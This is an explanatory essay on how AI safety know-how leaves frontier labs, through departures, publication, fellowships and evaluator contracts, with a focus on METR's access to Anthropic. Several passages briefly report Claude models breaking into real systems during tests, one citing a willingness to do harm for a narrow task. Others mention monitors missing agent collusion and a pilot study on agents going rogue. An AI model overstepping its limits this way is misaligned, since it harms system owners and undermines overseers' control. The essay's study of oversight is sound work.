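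A few people can get some of the access back. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. The team's six members received company hardware and a place to work, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. But six places are few compared with the number of people who might leave.

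New knowledge inside a lab also doesn't help outsiders until it gets out. The choice between leaving and staying depends on how many lessons reach outsiders and how soon, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a researcher learns ten useful lessons a year and the lab publishes three of them. After four years, 28 of the researcher's 40 lessons are unpublished. If the researcher leaves then and can lawfully pass on a quarter of those as general judgement, outsiders soon get seven lessons. If the researcher stays three more years, outsiders instead get nine new lessons through publication over that time.

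Whether leaving gets more lessons to outsiders depends on how much the researcher's replacement publishes. Staying is slightly better if nobody takes over the job, because outsiders get nine lessons instead of seven. If the replacement is as productive as the researcher, outsiders get nine published lessons as well as the seven the researcher passes on after leaving. Leaving is better as long as the replacement publishes more than two-ninths, or about 22 per cent, of what the researcher would have published. That threshold rises to about 69 per cent if the researcher can pass on only a tenth of the unpublished lessons.

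The example counts all lessons as equally valuable and leaves out the researcher's new work outside the lab. It also leaves out what the lab does with the lessons it never publishes, which may be the most important omission.

### What the lab loses

Only the lab can apply a monitoring method to a model that nobody else has. If the person who understands the method leaves, the lab may use it badly or drop it, and the model's users bear part of the risk.

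Evidence from medical research suggests that one departure does limited damage, since former colleagues kept citing a star scientist's articles about as often as before. That finding covers only published work and single moves, so it gives little reason to expect limited damage in a case like OpenAI's in 2024, when by Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate about half of the staff working on AGI safety left within months. Those who stayed could still read the papers, but fewer people remained who remembered why a project had failed.

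A researcher who publishes from outside may also help several labs at once. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers at AI companies study other companies' papers, system cards and risk reports to see how those companies handle practical problems such as monitoring. She says that competitors learn about each other's work mainly through public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. People have tried to set up private exchanges between labs and found it very hard.

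She adds that the public documents rarely contain enough practical detail for another company to copy the method and test whether it works. A former lab researcher knows which details are needed. They can't publish their old lab's settings, but they can make sure a nonprofit includes its own in its paper.

### Do leavers narrow outside research?

People who have spent years at a lab may keep the lab's view of which problems are worth studying. If outside groups hire many of them, those groups could end up studying what the labs already study, with less computing power.

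*Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) offers some indirect evidence. It compares how academic, industrial and mixed teams chose their subjects, how much effort they put into papers and code, and how well they did. The sample was 9,253 papers on computer vision, language processing, classifiers and expert systems, taken from Papers with Code, a website that linked AI papers to their software.

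Purely academic teams still wrote most of the papers, and their habits differed clearly from those of companies. Mixed teams of academics and company researchers were closer to industry in their research questions and working practices, and their papers and code were more successful. Houssard concludes that if universities are becoming more like companies, it is happening through these mixed teams. Earlier studies that Houssard reviews found that AI research with company authors concentrates on a limited range of tasks and methods.

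This doesn't show that hiring former lab staff narrows a group's research. Houssard didn't follow people from job to job or look at safety research separately. The study classified authors by where they worked when the paper appeared, so a professor who had left Google a month earlier would count as an academic. If former employees had brought company habits with them, the comparison could have counted those habits as academic ones. Academics who already shared a company's interests may also have been the most likely to write papers with it.

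The examples from safety research are mixed. Geoffrey Irving's institute funded economists and complexity theorists who were new to alignment, so in that case a leaver helped broaden the field. People who resign because they dislike a lab's priorities are also unlikely to adopt all of those priorities elsewhere. They could still bring preferences they are less aware of, such as favoring experiments that give a clear number within a week. An outside group can limit this by letting colleagues who have never worked at a lab choose some of its projects. Spreading researchers across organizations should also reduce the groupthink that worried Carlsmith, compared with having them all stay at Anthropic.

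### Safety know-how that makes models stronger

Some safety methods make models more useful and therefore more profitable. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, and companies later used it to turn raw language models into products such as ChatGPT. Researchers who leave and share a method like this could speed up the AI race when they meant to slow it.

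The risk varies greatly with the know-how. A competitor gains little from learning that a certain monitor misses collusion between agents, but could gain a lot from a training recipe that stops agents from losing track of long tasks, even if the lab developed the recipe to keep them within their instructions. Carlsmith thinks parts of the safety community have been too fastidious about safety work that speeds up capabilities, but sees arguments on both sides.

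Where the researcher goes also matters, because a rival lab can use their know-how directly in its next model. A nonprofit that doesn't train frontier models has no such use for it, and can report a danger in a paper while leaving out the recipe that addressed it. Since many people who leave one lab join another, a move to a nonprofit may keep some capability know-how from reaching a competitor.

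Publication removes that control, because every lab can read the paper. In its November 2026 assessment, METR found that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information. A former employee working from memory, without a list of what the lab considers dangerous to release, could easily misjudge what is safe to disclose.

### Papers, visits and contracts

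Departure competes with three other ways of getting know-how out of a lab: publication, temporary exchanges of staff, and contracts that give evaluators access.

| Channel | Speed | Detail | Independence | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure | Days in California, possibly a year from London | Skill and judgement, few confidential results | Own choice of subject, but old contracts and perhaps shares | One person's decision |
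| Publication | Weeks or months, if it happens | Whatever the lab includes | The lab chooses | Anyone can check what appears |
| Secondment or fellowship | Months | Skills learned side by side | The host usually sets the terms | Lasts as long as both sides want it |
| Evaluator contract | Weeks or months | Much for the evaluator, less for the public | The lab may be able to redact | The lab can end it |

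Publication reaches the most people and lets them look for mistakes, as theorists did when they repaired the proof about AI debate. It works best for a finished method and badly for one that failed, because a lab has little reason to write up a failure.

A secondment, in which someone works at another organisation for a fixed time and then returns, suits skills that are hard to write down. The Glasgow physicists learned how to hang a sapphire crystal this way, and Scott Aaronson did a longer version when he spent two years at OpenAI on leave from his university. Returning visitors are bound by a confidentiality agreement, much as leavers are, but the host has at least agreed in advance that they will go.

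Fellowships can avoid part of that problem. When Anthropic launched its fellows programme in late 2024, it planned for its researchers to guide fellows, who would work mainly with public models and aim to publish a paper. Under those terms, a fellow gets an experienced researcher's opinion of their ideas every week without seeing many secrets, and can talk about the work afterwards. That may be the easiest way to pass on research taste. But outsiders won't learn how an unreleased model behaves, and the lab's staff have a large say in which problems the fellows take up.

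Outside evaluators with contracts see the most of the labs' unpublished safety work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it wants evaluators to study the safety material it can't publish, and to publish their own evidence and conclusions instead. It is working with METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. METR's reviews give the best picture of how much safety knowledge leaves the labs this way.

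### What METR saw and what it could publish

Jurkovic and colleagues read only the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report for their October 2026 review, which they call "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

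The internal version also contained examples that the public one left out, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic had published an appendix on how it monitors its models, including a section on the limitations. Readers of that appendix could now learn from METR that they should trust the monitoring less, but they still couldn't read the examples.

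An outside group trying to build a better monitor would need those examples, or at least a description of what went wrong. A former member of Anthropic's monitoring team might be able to explain what went wrong from memory, but would probably break a confidentiality agreement by doing so. The reviewers published their overall judgement with Anthropic's consent, after minor changes that left the conclusions the same.

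METR's study of research speed, published in November, involved far more access. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR, but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

The public learned some things from this that it couldn't have from Anthropic's own report. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

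Readers had much less help judging METR's own estimate. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 times when models from other labs are included. Anthropic's redactions hid most of METR's best evidence from readers, but METR had secured the right to say so and published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

More access doesn't always mean more redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study of whether AI agents could go rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from omissions noted in the report, the companies withheld almost nothing that mattered to its conclusions. The difference may come from the subject, since a competitor can use facts about research speed more easily than facts about rogue agents.

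Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and tell good evaluators from lenient ones. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in came fairly close to that standard. It included an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and code.

Independence is harder to secure. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it is small, has close social ties to lab staff, and has only the access that Anthropic chooses to give. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't remove its supervisor. This criticism is strongest against the idea that METR could stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous. METR doesn't need that power to carry knowledge out of the lab, as long as its access lasts. METR also disclosed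 the social ties itself.

Hiring former lab staff doesn't solve this problem, because they may be evaluating their friends' work. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators also shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate, so a former employee who has kept theirs wouldn't qualify.

Departures therefore add the most where the other channels are weak. An evaluator has to answer the questions in its contract, and a lab publishes what it thinks is worth the effort. A former researcher can spend years on a problem the lab dropped and advise many outside groups that no lab would give access.

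### How a lab might respond

A lab that expects its researchers to leave could publish more, so that the information comes out in its own words. Anthropic has become more open about some of its failures. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes changes the company made after Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models, one of which was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

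The July incidents explain Anthropic's move towards outside review better than the resignations do. The company wrote on 31 August that it was planning an independent review by METR, before either Coxon or Joe Benton had gone public. The resignations may still have affected how much access Anthropic offered. It promised evaluators employee-like access on 12 September, four days after Coxon announced his resignation and one day after Benton explained his.

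The contract also led Anthropic to discover the fourth break-in, which its staff found only because they were gathering transcripts for METR. A researcher's departure would not have had that effect, because someone who has left can't make former colleagues search their records.

In 2024, OpenAI released former staff from non-disparagement agreements after Kokotajlo refused to sign one, which is a clearer case of a lab reacting to someone who left. The release freed them to criticise the company but not to share its unpublished research.

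A lab could also respond to departures by telling its own staff less. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had cut the number of employees who could see sensitive work on new algorithms. Staff on one project had to check that a colleague had clearance before discussing it in a shared office. OpenAI reportedly did this because it feared espionage by foreign competitors, so this doesn't show that departures cause secrecy, but the same rules would limit what future leavers could take with them. The survey finding that employers share more with staff who knowingly accepted a noncompete is only weak evidence that departures make companies secretive.

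No lab is publicly known to have restricted what its safety staff can see because others had left for outside research. Such a restriction would hinder the lab's own safety work, because researchers need to see failures to fix them. A lab could more easily open its records to a few chosen evaluators while limiting what most of its employees see. An evaluator such as METR would then know more than it does today, but outside groups without a contract would find fewer people to hire with much useful knowledge to pass on.
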